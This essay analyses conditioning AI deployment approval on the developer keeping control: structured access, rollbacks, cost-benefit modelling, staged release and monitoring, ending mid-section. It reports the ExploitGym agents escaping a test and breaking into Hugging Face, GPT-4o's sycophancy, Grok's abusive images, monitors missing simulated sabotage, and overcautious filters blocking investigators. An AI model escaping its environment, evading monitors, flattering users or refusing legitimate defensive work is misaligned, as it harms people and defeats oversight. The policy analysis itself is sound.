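# Conditioning permission to deploy an AI system on the developer keeping control of it for life

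## What it means to tie permission to continuing control

A continuing-control condition is a term of a deployment approval that requires the developer of an AI system to remain able to monitor, change, restrict and stop the system while it is in use. Because the condition requires only the ability, a developer can comply without ever switching its model off, but it is in breach if it loses track of a customer's copies, even if those copies have harmed nobody.

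The case for tying permission to continuing control starts from the weakness of testing before release. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a user who found, years after OpenAI first deployed its language model GPT-3, that the string "solidgoldmagikarp" made it malfunction in a way nobody had documented. That fault was minor, but the paper's concern is that users will discover dangerous abilities in the same way, after the regulator has approved the system.

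### Weights, inference and who can stop a model

A trained model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers it learned in training. *Certified Safe* (2024), which proposes licensing advanced AI in the way aircraft are certified, describes the weights after training as a single computer file somewhere in the developer's lab. Running the model to produce answers or actions, which is called inference, takes this file, some software and enough computing power.

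Anderljung and colleagues estimated in 2023 that training the most advanced models cost tens of millions of dollars, and a year later *Certified Safe* gave a figure above a hundred million. Running a trained model is far cheaper, though the largest models seldom run on consumer hardware and their users mostly rent machines in data centres. Anyone who obtains a model's weights is therefore about as well placed to run it as the company that trained it, without having paid for the training.

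In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) describes model weights as both information that people can inspect, copy and pass on, and a tool that does useful work on the right computer. A developer can let others use the tool without giving them the information, which it could not take back once shared.

Whoever controls the computer a model runs on decides whether it keeps running. If the developer runs the model on its own computers, it can shut the model off. If a customer holds the weights on its own machine, the developer has to ask the customer to stop, go to court, or rely on a lock it built into the copy beforehand. With an open-weight model, whose weights anyone may download and run, the developer has no list of people to ask.

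Legal terms alone do little to keep a developer in control of a model. In February 2023 Meta announced a language model called LLaMA and gave the weights only to researchers who applied for them. Anderljung and colleagues report that within a week users had posted the weights on several websites, in breach of Meta's terms. Meta still had its legal rights under those terms but no practical way to stop people from using the model.

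Partial release has worked no better. Microsoft researchers thought their chatbot DialoGPT was too prone to offensive output, so they published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users could get no text from the model unless they found a substitute for the missing code online, which gave them full use of it. Shevlane concludes that no level of partial disclosure lets users do good with a model while preventing them from doing harm.

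Keeping the weights private doesn't fully protect a model either, because others can train a weaker model on its outputs, a technique called distillation. In March 2023, Stanford researchers did a version of this for less than $600, using sample answers from an OpenAI model to adapt LLaMA. The result, Alpaca, probably fell short of the OpenAI model. Stanford later took Alpaca offline over cost and safety, but the code and instructions for rebuilding it stayed public.

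### How the condition differs from its neighbours

Few approvals end a regulator's oversight of a product. In the US, the Federal Aviation Administration can ground planes it has approved, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can recall drugs. But a recall relies on the product existing in a limited quantity. *Certified Safe* retells the case of Elixir Sulfanilamide, a 1937 medicine that contained a poison used as antifreeze. The FDA sent out nearly all its inspectors and chemists and recovered the remaining 234 gallons, but by then more than 100 people had died. An AI model is a file, and anyone who holds it can easily make more copies. A regulator that wants to be able to recall a model therefore has to secure the means before release, and the continuing-control condition writes that requirement into the permission. The permission may be an ordinary approval or an exemption, which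 is official permission to deploy a product that does not meet a standard, usually with conditions attached.

A company can also promise to keep control of its models without a regulator requiring it. The largest current example is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #83*. The companies have since agreed to hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards for those controls by the end of January 2027. These pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline to finish, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. President Trump called the accord "morally binding". Its text says that it may make sense to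 turn the steps into law over time, as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) note in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Until that happens, a signatory that drops a pledge risks embarrassment, but not the loss of permission to deploy that could follow from breaking a condition of approval.

A government's power to order a shutdown is also different from the condition that a developer keep control, though people easily confuse the two because both end with a model being shut down. An order works only if its recipient can carry it out. If the US government had told Meta in March 2023 to stop every copy of LLaMA, Meta could have stopped only its own copies. Conversely, a developer may be able to stop a model but see no reason to, and the model will keep running unless someone has the legal power to overrule the developer. The condition ensures that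 the developer can stop the model, but it doesn't settle who may require a shutdown. An approval that leaves this open in effect gives the decision to the developer.

### The forms of control

Regulators and developers can choose from five main forms of control, and most real arrangements combine several. In hosted-only access, users send requests to a model on computers the developer controls and never receive the weights. A revocable licence lets someone use a model until the developer withdraws permission, by legal notice, technical means or both. In a remote update, the developer changes a deployed model or its safeguards without the user's help; an update that restores an earlier version of the model is a rollback. Shutdown means stopping a model's inference wherever the developer or an authority can reach it. Usage monitoring means recording or automatically checking requests and answers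 to find misuse or malfunction.

| Form of control | Who acts | On what machine | What the customer holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted-only access | The developer, which answers or refuses each request | Computers the developer owns or rents | An account and the answers it has received |
| Revocable licence | The developer, by sending notice, closing an account or letting a key expire; after a bare legal notice, the customer has to stop the model itself | The developer's servers for an account, the customer's machine for a local copy | A right of use, with or without a copy of the weights |
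| Remote update | The developer, which changes the model or its filters or restores an older version | Wherever the model runs; a customer's machine must be connected and accept the change | An account, or a local copy that changes over time (and perhaps a saved copy of the old version) |
| Shutdown | The developer, on its own decision or on an authority's order | Every machine that the developer or the authority can reach | A dead account, or a file that no longer runs if the lock on it holds |
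| Usage monitoring | The developer or a contractor, often by means of automatic filters | The developer's servers; a customer's machine only if software there sends reports back | An account whose traffic the developer can read, or a local copy with reporting software |

Hosted-only access makes the other four forms of control easy, because the developer can quickly change the model, read the traffic and close accounts on its own servers. Once a customer has a local copy, each of the other forms depends on software that the developer installed in advance and that the customer leaves alone. Shevlane thought a time-limited licence key could let a developer withdraw a local copy, though less securely than closing a hosted account, and saw no way for the developer to police the copy's use directly. One partial remedy is remote attestation, a cryptographic proof of which software a distant machine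 is running.

The table's last column also shows what the customer gives up. A firm that has built its business on the supplier's system, but holds only an account, may be unable to leave without large cost or delay. Economists call this lock-in, and it grows as the developer's control gets stronger.

### Two meanings of "lifetime"

A condition that lasts "for the lifetime of the system" can mean that control must last until the last copy of the model stops running, or that it lasts only until the developer ceases to exist. The difference is usually small for a hosted model, since a company that closes stops paying for the computers. It is large when copies run on customers' machines, because they can keep working after the developer goes bankrupt, with nobody left to send them an update. For an open-weight model, no one could ever establish when the last copy stopped running.

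If the purpose is safety, control should last until no copy of the model remains, because a model is no less dangerous when its developer is insolvent. But a company cannot perform duties after it ceases to exist. A regulator that wants control to last until the final copy is gone therefore has to provide for a successor, or require copies that stop running automatically when nobody renews their permission. If a rule says only "lifetime", it will probably be read as the developer's lifetime, because that is the only period of control the developer can promise alone.

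### Where the idea comes from

The technical half of this idea is called structured access. Shevlane defined it in 2022 as a controlled interaction between an AI system and its user that prevents the user from doing harm with the system and from altering or rebuilding it to escape the restrictions. Both protections are necessary, because even if a developer trains a model to refuse dangerous requests, a user who has the weights can retrain it to comply.

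Shevlane's main example was GPT-3, which OpenAI offered only through its own servers. OpenAI considered some uses safe (such as extracting keywords), banned others (such as spam), and judged others case by case (such as writing social media posts). It could monitor traffic, cut off customers who broke the rules, and change the rules later. In a shorter essay, *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, Shevlane connected this to the Collingridge dilemma, the theory that a technology's effects become clear only once they are irreversible. A developer that has kept the only copies can still withdraw or restrict access.

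Shevlane did not rule out structured access for copies on users' machines, and listed methods such as encrypting the weights or building a network that fails if anyone alters it. He called this approach an uphill struggle, but worth attempting where a hosted model is unsuitable. A driverless car, for example, cannot rely on an internet connection.

One objection is that continuing control concentrates power in the developer. Shevlane replied that governments or independent bodies could set the rules of access, and that open release lets each user use the model freely but gives them no say in how others use it. The second point is sound, but the first depends on institutions that were still only a suggestion in 2022, and OpenAI remained free to drop its arrangement at any time.

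The next year, Anderljung and colleagues, who included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, doubted that self-regulation would be enough for the most capable models. They considered requiring a licence for wide deployment, which the regulator would grant and keep in force as long as the deployer showed that it met a set of safety standards. Their draft standards included repeating a light risk assessment about every three months and being legally and technically able to roll a model back at short notice, for example by not publishing its weights until that appeared safe. They warned that a sudden rollback is itself dangerous in some uses, and advised against putting a model to such uses without robust protection.

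They thought, however, that licensing suited only the highest-risk activities and might have been excessive for the models of 2023. They also warned that it could entrench the licensed companies and that governments could abuse it. They did not want control to be permanent in every case. For a model with no known severe risk but much uncertainty, they suggested limits on passing the weights to high-risk parties and careful monitoring for perhaps 12 months, after which the restrictions could be lifted if no problems had emerged.

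*Certified Safe* set out the most detailed procedure. Under its scheme, a developer needs authorisation before training a very large model. The developer also agrees with the regulator on a list of requirements and runs experiments to show that the model meets them. If it succeeds, the regulator issues a deployment card that states where and how the developer may deploy the model, and every other deployment is illegal. The card may require emergency shutdown procedures and outside monitoring. A second document, the instructions for continued safety, requires periodic tests, incident reports and inspections for as long as the model is deployed. The certificate needs no regular renewal, but the regulator can suspend or revoke it.

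That is very nearly a continuing-control condition, lasting until the last copy stops running. Its weakness is enforcement. The proposal classes deployment outside the permitted terms, such as secret use inside the company or substitution of a different model, as a deep problem that could defeat the scheme unless much more work is done. It leaves open whether regulators could catch a developer that quietly abandons its safety measures.

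As of December 2026, statutes in California, New York and Illinois require transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). AiSeek's *Trump Administration Imposes New AI Safety Rules* (2026) reports that a federal duty to report and remedy security incidents was introduced in October. A federal duty to keep models stoppable and a formal licence to release them still exist only in bills. However, in *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) regard approval before release as already the Trump administration's practice.

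## Deciding whether the condition is worth imposing

A regulator that already examines AI models before release has to decide whether to require lasting developer control as well. The main argument for requiring it is that it keeps a release reversible. This argument has three premises: some hazards appear only after release, a developer that has kept control can undo a release, and the ability to undo it is valuable even before anyone knows whether it will be needed. Each premise fits some hazards much better than others, so a regulator should test all three before estimating the burden of the condition.

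### Hazards that appear only after release

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models in its chatbot ChatGPT, and accidentally made it sycophantic. The new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the automated tests before launch had generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went with the users' verdict. It completed the rollout on a Friday, and by Sunday the problem was clear from live use.

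The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, uses the term "evaluation gap" to mean that tests before release do not reliably predict a model's usefulness or risk after release. One cause is that models have become better at telling a test from real use, so a dangerous ability may stay hidden until after release. Other causes would remain even if models could not tell the difference. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) points out that people change their behaviour in response to a system and find uses for it that nobody planned. Anderljung and colleagues add that new techniques can make a model more capable after its release.

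This point is easy to overstate, though, because many hazards that appear after release are ones that nobody tested for. For example, a few testers had noticed something wrong with GPT-4o, and OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process after the rollback. The case for continuing control rests on the risk that remains after the best available tests, which is smaller than the risk that remains after the tests the developer happened to run.

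### What a developer can undo

A developer with full control of a deployed system can prevent only future harm. OpenAI began restoring the earlier GPT-4o on the Monday, and the rollback took about 24 hours. This was quick because OpenAI hosts ChatGPT itself, but the company could not undo whatever people had done on the model's advice in the five days since the newer version began rolling out.

The developer must also be willing to use its control. xAI ran its chatbot Grok on X, a social network under the same owner. OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026) reports that Grok generated and shared around 3 million such images between 29 December 2025 and 9 January 2026, with 23,000 of them probably showing minors. (The total is extrapolated from a sample of 20,000 images, as The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions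 of sexualized images* explains.) Restrictions came only after widespread harm and a public outcry. xAI could already restrict Grok, so a condition requiring it to have that ability would have changed nothing.

Shutting down a model also doesn't restore life before it, especially if its users have come to depend on it. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, give the example of language models in secondary schools, which may be impossible to remove even after it becomes clear that they harm learning. The developer could switch off the model overnight, but the schools would have built their teaching around it.

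### The value of keeping the choice open

The idea that an option has value before anyone uses it comes from environmental economics. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) showed that uncertainty about an activity's environmental costs is, in important cases, itself a reason to restrict the activity. Anyone who makes an irreversible decision now gives up the chance to use better information that may arrive later. Economists call the value of that chance quasi-option value, and it exists even for a decision-maker who is not averse to risk.

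OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, illustrates the value of waiting with a forest that the owner can either clear for farmland or preserve. An owner who clears it at once has no choice left to make, but one who waits for one period learns what the forest is worth before deciding. If it proves valuable, preserving it yields 320 in total and clearing it yields 140. If it does not, preserving it yields 60 and clearing it yields 140. An owner who waits therefore gets 320 if the forest proves valuable and 140 if it does not, while one who promised at the start to preserve it forever gets 320 or 60.

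Publishing a model's weights resembles clearing the forest. Releasing the model under control resembles waiting, except that people can use the model in the meantime and learn from using it. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) shows how much this learning matters. In Gans's model, each unit of AI use brings a benefit b and, with probability μ, a larger damage d. A regulator finds out about the damage only if people use the system. There are two periods, and the regulator values the second at a fraction δ of the first.

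If the regulator can stop the system after the first period, full release has a positive expected value as long as the chance of harm, μ, is below (1 + δ)b / (d + δb). (Gans's draft prints a minus sign in the denominator, but his payoffs give a plus.) If nobody can reverse adoption, immediate full release is best only when μ is at most b / ((1 + δ)d − δb). With invented values of 1 for b, 5 for d and 0.9 for δ, full release is worthwhile up to a 32% chance of harm if it is reversible, but only up to about 12% if it is not. Above 12% in the irreversible case, the regulator should allow a smaller rollout or none.

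That result depends on the assumption that people learn about harm only by using AI. Acemoglu and Lensman assume instead that society learns over time, however few people use the technology, and they find that gradual adoption is best. Which assumption fits depends on the hazard. Laboratory work can show whether a model helps someone design a pathogen, but only real use can show what months of flattery do to people. Continuing control is more valuable against harms that only real use can reveal, because a regulator can learn about the others by waiting, without exposing anyone.

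An unused power can also be worthless. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a study of how firms adopt AI, repeats a warning from the management scholars Adner and Levinthal that an option needs a credible right, a limited downside and a real decision later. A developer that has published its weights no longer has the right in practice, and one that would never switch off its main product has no real decision to make.

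### Pricing the condition

A regulator can combine these considerations in one formula:

**benefit = p × L × r × s × (1 − f)**

Here p is the chance that a serious hazard emerges after release, and L is the harm it would do if nobody intervened. The factor r is the chance that the developer notices the hazard, decides to act and succeeds. At that moment, s is the share of the harm still to come, and f is the share of that harm that happens anyway because people turn to substitutes.

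Suppose that p is 5%, L is $10 billion, r is 0.8 and s is 0.7. All the figures in this example are invented. The benefit is $280 million before accounting for substitutes. It falls to $140 million if half of the harm would happen anyway through other models, and to $224 million if a fifth would.

For the costs, suppose the condition prevents $100 million of useful activity and creates a 2% chance of a wrongful shutdown costing $3 billion. The expected cost is then $160 million. The condition is therefore worth imposing when f is 0.2 but not when it is 0.5, and the break-even point is about 0.43. The table varies the other assumptions one at a time.

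| Invented assumptions | Benefit ($ million) | Cost ($ million) | Net ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| f = 0.5 | 140 | 160 | −20 |
| f = 0.2 | 224 | 160 | +64 |
| f = 0.2, but control works only half the time (r = 0.5) | 140 | 160 | −20 |
| f = 0.2, but the developer acts late (s = 0.3) | 96 | 160 | −64 |
| f = 0.5, but the chance of a wrongful shutdown is 1% | 140 | 130 | +10 |

The value of f depends heavily on the hazard. A criminal who loses access to one model will look for another, and *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites an estimate that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only six months to a year. For misuse, then, f may start low for a new and unusually capable model and rise within months, so a regulator has to check what else is available. A regulator concerned about malfunctions can usually assume a low f, because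 customers of a model with a dangerous fault do not look for the same fault elsewhere.

The harm from lost uses is easy to overlook because it often falls on people with good intentions. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, investigated a break-in by AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff first sent the attackers' commands to leading hosted models for analysis. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then did the work with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines. The blocks delayed Hugging Face's analysis, but a customer without the hardware or a suitable open model could not have done it at all. A full estimate of the condition's harms should also include dependence on a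 single supplier.

The condition's benefits and drawbacks both depend on what the developer would do without it. A company that would host its model anyway, for commercial reasons, gives up little, and the public gains little, mainly protection against the company changing its mind. The benefits and drawbacks are both greatest when the developer would otherwise hand over the weights.

Nobody has good data on p, but a regulator can work out how high p must be for the condition to be worth imposing. With the other figures as above, that threshold is 3.6% when f is 0.2 and 5.7% when f is 0.5. The regulator then only has to judge whether p is above or below the threshold, which is still hard but easier than estimating p.

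The regulator should not add extra value for keeping options open, because the formula already includes what the option would save and how likely that is. The OECD chapter likewise treats quasi-option value as a reminder to decide rationally, not as a separate benefit to add. It also describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which quasi-option value mattered much less than getting the ordinary estimates right. For an AI model, those estimates are L and f.

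### Which hazards the condition reaches

Continuing control works best against harm that builds up over days or weeks on machines the developer can reach. Examples include the GPT-4o update, a fraud campaign that relies on a hosted model, and a newly discovered way around a model's safeguards that spreads among users. In such cases the developer has time to notice the problem and act before most of the harm occurs.

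Some harm is complete before anyone can order a shutdown. If a model tells someone even once how to make a biological weapon, switching it off does not take the answer back. *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices with such weapons. Automatic filters are a form of continuing control that can still help, since they act before the user sees the answer, but they catch only what their designers thought to look for. For the answers that filters miss, the regulator has to rely on testing before release and on its willingness to refuse approval.

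A deployment condition also does not cover hazards that arise before deployment or inside the developer. The agents that broke into Hugging Face came from an internal OpenAI test called ExploitGym, which measured how well the company's models could find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI (2026) explains that it had turned off its usual filters against cyber misuse to measure the models' full ability. The test environment had no direct internet access, but it could reach an internal store of software packages, and the agents escaped through flaws in that store.

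OpenAI had warnings before the agents reached the internet on 8 July. On 27 June, according to its later technical report, a monitoring tool detected unusual scanning of the company's research network. Staff traced the scanning to ExploitGym and advised that they did not need to stop the run. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the package store. OpenAI took it offline, repaired it and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July.

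Between 11 and 13 July, the agents broke into Hugging Face, which they had correctly guessed might hold solutions to the test. In under 13 hours, they went from running code in one part of its systems to having administrator access across several groups of servers. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, investigated independently and found that about 700 agents had joined the attack (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

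Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and announced it on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI received an alert about its own systems on 19 July and found the connection the next day. It stopped the ExploitGym runs but did not halt all training and inference of the main model until 25 July. It had missed another version from the same family, which it shut down on 29 July.

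No condition of release could have applied to the main model, because OpenAI never intended to release it. The attack also involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale. A broadly worded approval might have covered OpenAI's internal copies of that model, but Greenblatt attributes only about 5% of the activity to it. OpenAI reports that the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT can reduce the models' tendency to attack infrastructure in this test more than a hundredfold. If so, customers' copies were much safer than the ones in the test. But a regulator that wants to know a model's full abilities before approving it will want a test like this one, without those safeguards.

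The arrangements for release would not have helped either. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) notes that large AI companies had agreed to show new models to the US authorities before release, but that this would not stop a product still in testing. To cover such a model, a duty would have to apply from the time the developer has it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* includes among its priorities secure infrastructure for notifying outside authorities of internal deployments above a regulatory threshold.

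Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* reports that Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran responded to the incident with a bill that would require developers to maintain a kill switch. The requirement could extend to models in testing, but it would probably have made little difference on 27 June, when OpenAI could have stopped the run and its staff saw no need to.

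### Testing, staged release and liability

Instead of requiring continuing control, a regulator could rely on testing before release. The great advantage of testing is that it can prevent harm altogether, and it sometimes works. In August 2026 OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" level in its own risk framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests that OpenAI may have been the first leading developer to publicly slow a model over cyber risks. OpenAI knew what to look for when it tested Astra, which it had not known with GPT-4o.

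Better testing also weakens the case for continuing control. If it cut p from 5% to 3% in the example above, the benefit with f at 0.2 would fall to $134 million, and the condition would no longer be worth its cost. A regulator with money for only better testing or continuing control should compare what each would add.

Staged release limits the number of people exposed while the developer learns. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) recommends it for open-weight models, with concrete safety criteria that a developer can test at each stage, and says that a model that cannot meet them should not be released. Unlike under a lifelong condition, the restrictions can eventually be lifted, which allows the uses they prevented.

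But a small trial reveals little. In Gans's model, the chance of a warning equals the share of possible users who have adopted the system, so a trial with 5% of them has only a 5% chance of exposing a real harm. A trial also reveals only what somebody measures. OpenAI tried the GPT-4o update on a small group first, and the group's approval was part of the problem. If the last stage is publishing the weights, the developer can no longer withdraw the system when a hazard that the trials missed comes to light.

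Liability lets the developer release as it likes but makes it pay for the harm. In another paper, Gans finds that instruments that apply after the event, particularly liability, outperform advance restrictions in many scenarios. A court can judge what happened, while a regulator has to guess in advance. But a company with $1 billion to lose has little reason to worry about the other $9 billion of a $10 billion harm. Victims also have to show which model caused the damage, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists how to use technical traces to assign responsibility as a question that still needs research.

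Liability gives the developer a reason to act, which the condition alone does not. If xAI had expected to pay for each day that Grok went on producing the images, it would probably have restricted Grok sooner. But liability can also discourage a shutdown, because customers who lose money in a mistaken one may sue. A developer that fears their claims more than the victims' will hesitate, so a regulator that combines liability with continuing control should decide in advance who pays when a good-faith shutdown turns out to be unnecessary.

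## Controlling a model that runs on the developer's own computers

A developer that hosts its own model can easily refuse the next request. It is much harder to notice a harmful use among millions of harmless ones, judge it correctly, and find everything else that has to stop along with the model.

### One fraud, from request to shutdown

Suppose a man opens an account on a hosted service so he can defraud a bank's customers. He asks the model to write messages that appear to come from the bank's security team, then sets up an agent to find victims and send them the messages.

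Before the model answers, a classifier, usually a smaller and cheaper model, scores his request for forbidden content. Another classifier may score the answer before he sees it. Suppose the first classifier lets his request through because real banks send very similar messages.

The server records the request, the answer, the account and the time, so the developer can investigate later. One security message is unremarkable, but four hundred addressed to different people from a day-old account look like fraud. OpenAI uses both classifiers and this kind of later investigation for its released models. According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), its AI agents and human staff look for users involved in cyberattacks, biological weapons or distillation, and for misbehaviour by the model itself. They can combine evidence from several accounts,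 which a check on a single request cannot do.

A human reviewer then reads the suspicious conversations. The account might belong to a bank that is testing its own staff, so the reviewer needs context and may have to ask the customer for it. If the reviewer finds fraud, the developer closes the account. The man will probably open another, and the developer can then block his network address or demand proof of identity.

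If other fraudsters have learned the same method, closing accounts one by one will be too slow, so the developer has to change its safeguards. It can train a classifier on the new examples, as Anthropic did in 2025 after it found that a criminal had used its model Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. It can respond more quickly by rewriting the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation.

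Rolling back to an earlier version helps only if that version lacked the fault. If an update made the model more likely to impersonate banks, restoring the previous version fixes the problem for every user at once. If the previous version was just as useful to fraudsters, the developer has to restrict what the model can do or shut it down, and few developers would shut down a general-purpose model over one type of fraud.

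### Responses short of shutdown

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) sorts the possible responses to problems with a hosted model into five groups. The table gives examples from the paper, with the main argument for each response and its main weakness.

| Response | Examples | Argument for it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict users | Block particular people or groups; admit only approved customers | Blocking the offenders spares everyone else | Banned users come back under new names |
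| Limit frequency | Cap prompts per hour, users, or applications built on the model | Slows harm that depends on volume, such as mass disinformation | A single answer may be enough to do the harm |
| Restrict abilities | Filter answers; stop customers retraining the model; limit how far an agent can act alone | Removes the dangerous ability and leaves the rest | Filters miss new methods, and retraining takes time |
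| Restrict uses | Ban high-stakes applications; offer narrower versions; cut off access to tools | Protects the places where a failure would do most damage | The developer has to know what its customers really do |
| Shut down | Withdraw the model; cut the power; destroy it; forbid its return before an independent review | Works even when nobody yet knows the cause | Cuts off every customer, including those who rely on the model for safety |

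Developers can combine these measures. In one of the framework's hypothetical cases, a company raises the number of prompts it allows per hour, which makes autonomous agents practical for the first time. Political groups then use them to destabilise a small country. The company restores the old limit for everyone except customers it has already approved as critical to safety, such as emergency services. It spends several months identifying the culprits and adding restrictions before it raises the limit again.

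In another invented case, attackers use a leaked rival model to find ways around a company's filters faster than the company can repair them, and the company's model starts giving out instructions for making airborne rabies. The company considers keeping approved customers connected but decides against it because the attackers could break into those customers' accounts. Shutting the model down is the right response because every narrower measure depends on a barrier that the attackers can already get past.

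The milder responses make it easier to act early. O'Brien and colleagues recommend a low threshold for gentle measures such as filtering and a high one for shutdown. A developer that can only shut the model down has to choose between doing nothing and cutting off every customer, and it will usually wait for more evidence. A condition that requires the ability to take each of these steps is therefore safer than one that requires only the ability to shut the model down.

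Somebody must also have the authority to act at any hour. A third case in the framework has a model hijacking other users' requests at night to gain computing power. By 5 a.m. the security team understands what is happening, but the chief executive and the head of security are asleep. The team's leader orders a shutdown under a written plan. The framework leaves companies to divide this authority for themselves, but mentions Toyota's Andon cord, which any worker on the production line can pull to stop it. Many people with that power make a missed emergency less likely and a mistaken shutdown more likely. (Whether a government may order the shutdown is a separate question.)

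Customers need a fallback, such as an older model, ordinary software or a human operator, before anything goes wrong. The framework suggests writing this fallback into the contract. It also advises developers to exclude emergencies from any guarantee that the service will stay available, since such a guarantee pressures them to bring back a dangerous model.

A model becomes harder to withdraw as customers build on it. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before many products depended on either. O'Brien and colleagues expected companies to become less willing to withdraw models once other firms had built them into their products.

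### Why most alarms are false

All these responses depend on finding the harmful use first. Suppose a service handles 100 million conversations, of which 1,000 are seriously harmful. An automatic checker that catches 95% of the harmful conversations and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones would find 950 harmful conversations and miss 50. It would also flag about 100,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 1 in 100 of its alarms would be real.

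The checker is accurate by most standards, but most of its alarms are false because harmless conversations far outnumber harmful ones. Raising the catch rate from 95% to 100% would barely change the proportion of alarms that are false. To lower that proportion, the developer has to reduce the share of harmless conversations that the checker flags.

Suppose the 100 million conversations are one day's traffic, and a reviewer needs five minutes for each alarm and can review for six hours a day. One person can clear 72 alarms a day, so the service needs about 1,400 reviewers on duty every day. Over three days, each reviewer would find an average of two real cases and dismiss more than 200 false alarms. O'Brien and colleagues call the likely result alert fatigue, in which people who see constant false alarms begin to treat real ones as false too.

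Automatic bans would be worse. If every conversation came from a different user, the developer would ban about 100,000 innocent people to remove 950 guilty ones. Even with human review, reviewers who wrongly upheld only 1% of the false alarms would ban about 1,000 innocent people, slightly more than the number of offenders the checker found. A developer should therefore reserve bans for strong evidence and offer a quick appeal. Refusing a single answer on weak evidence does much less damage, though it still matters to a customer with an urgent and legitimate need.

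Review also invades privacy. In the example, staff would read about 100,000 innocent conversations a day. Many would be unusually sensitive, because a nurse asking about overdoses or a woman describing her violent husband is more likely to trigger an alarm than someone asking for a recipe.

A developer can pass the alarms through a second, slower automatic check before anyone reads them. The table compares some arrangements, again with invented figures.

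| Arrangement | Real cases found, of 1,000 | False alarms | Alarms that are real | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One check, as above | 950 | 99,999 | 0.9% | 1,402 |
| One stricter check, which catches 70% and wrongly flags 0.01% | 700 | 10,000 | 6.5% | 149 |
| Two checks; the second passes on 90% of real cases and 2% of false alarms | 855 | 2,000 | 30% | 40 |
| Two checks; the second passes on 90% of real cases and 20% of false alarms | 855 | 20,000 | 4.1% | 290 |

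The last two rows differ in how similar the checks' mistakes are. If a novel about a poisoner misleads both checks, the second check adds little. A developer that reports two layers of checking should therefore report how often both make the same mistake.

Looking at accounts instead of single conversations can also help. Suppose each user has ten conversations and false alarms occur at random. An innocent user has about a 1 in 100 chance of triggering at least one alarm, but only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of triggering two or more. A fraudster whose ten conversations are all harmful will almost certainly trigger several. In practice false alarms are not random, because a security researcher may trigger one every day. A rule that bans people after two alarms would ban users who, like Hugging Face's investigators in July 2026, work on attacks to stop them. One solution is to vet such users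 in advance. 日本時事新聞 describes two OpenAI programmes, Daybreak for cyber defence and Rosalind for the life sciences, that reserve stronger abilities for experts who have passed a review.

Layered checks use extra computing power. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system for training and evaluation in which simple detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (roughly a word or part of one) and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI estimated that this monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the inference it monitored. A service for the public has different traffic and may need less, but a regulator that requires such monitoring should expect it to raise costs noticeably.

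Developers seldom publish their monitors' error rates. Ellis (2026), in *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks*, reports that OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents examined tens of millions of sessions in five months. About 1,000 sessions produced alerts of moderate severity that needed human review, many of them from deliberate tests, and none produced an alert of the highest severity. That is fewer than one alert per 10,000 sessions, few enough for a small team to review. But so few alerts may mean either that little went wrong or that the monitor missed problems.

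Anthropic simulated sabotage to test how often its monitors would miss it. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, the monitors ran ten times on each of 40 specially designed attacks. Half of the attacks went undetected in all ten runs, and the monitors caught only eight every time. The attacks were meant to be hard to spot, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary fraud, but it suggests that a 95% catch rate would be optimistic for an agent that tries to hide what it is doing. If the monitors in the example caught only 50% of real cases and the false-alarm rate stayed the same, about one alarm in 200 would be real, and the monitors would miss 500 real cases.

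### What the developer keeps on record

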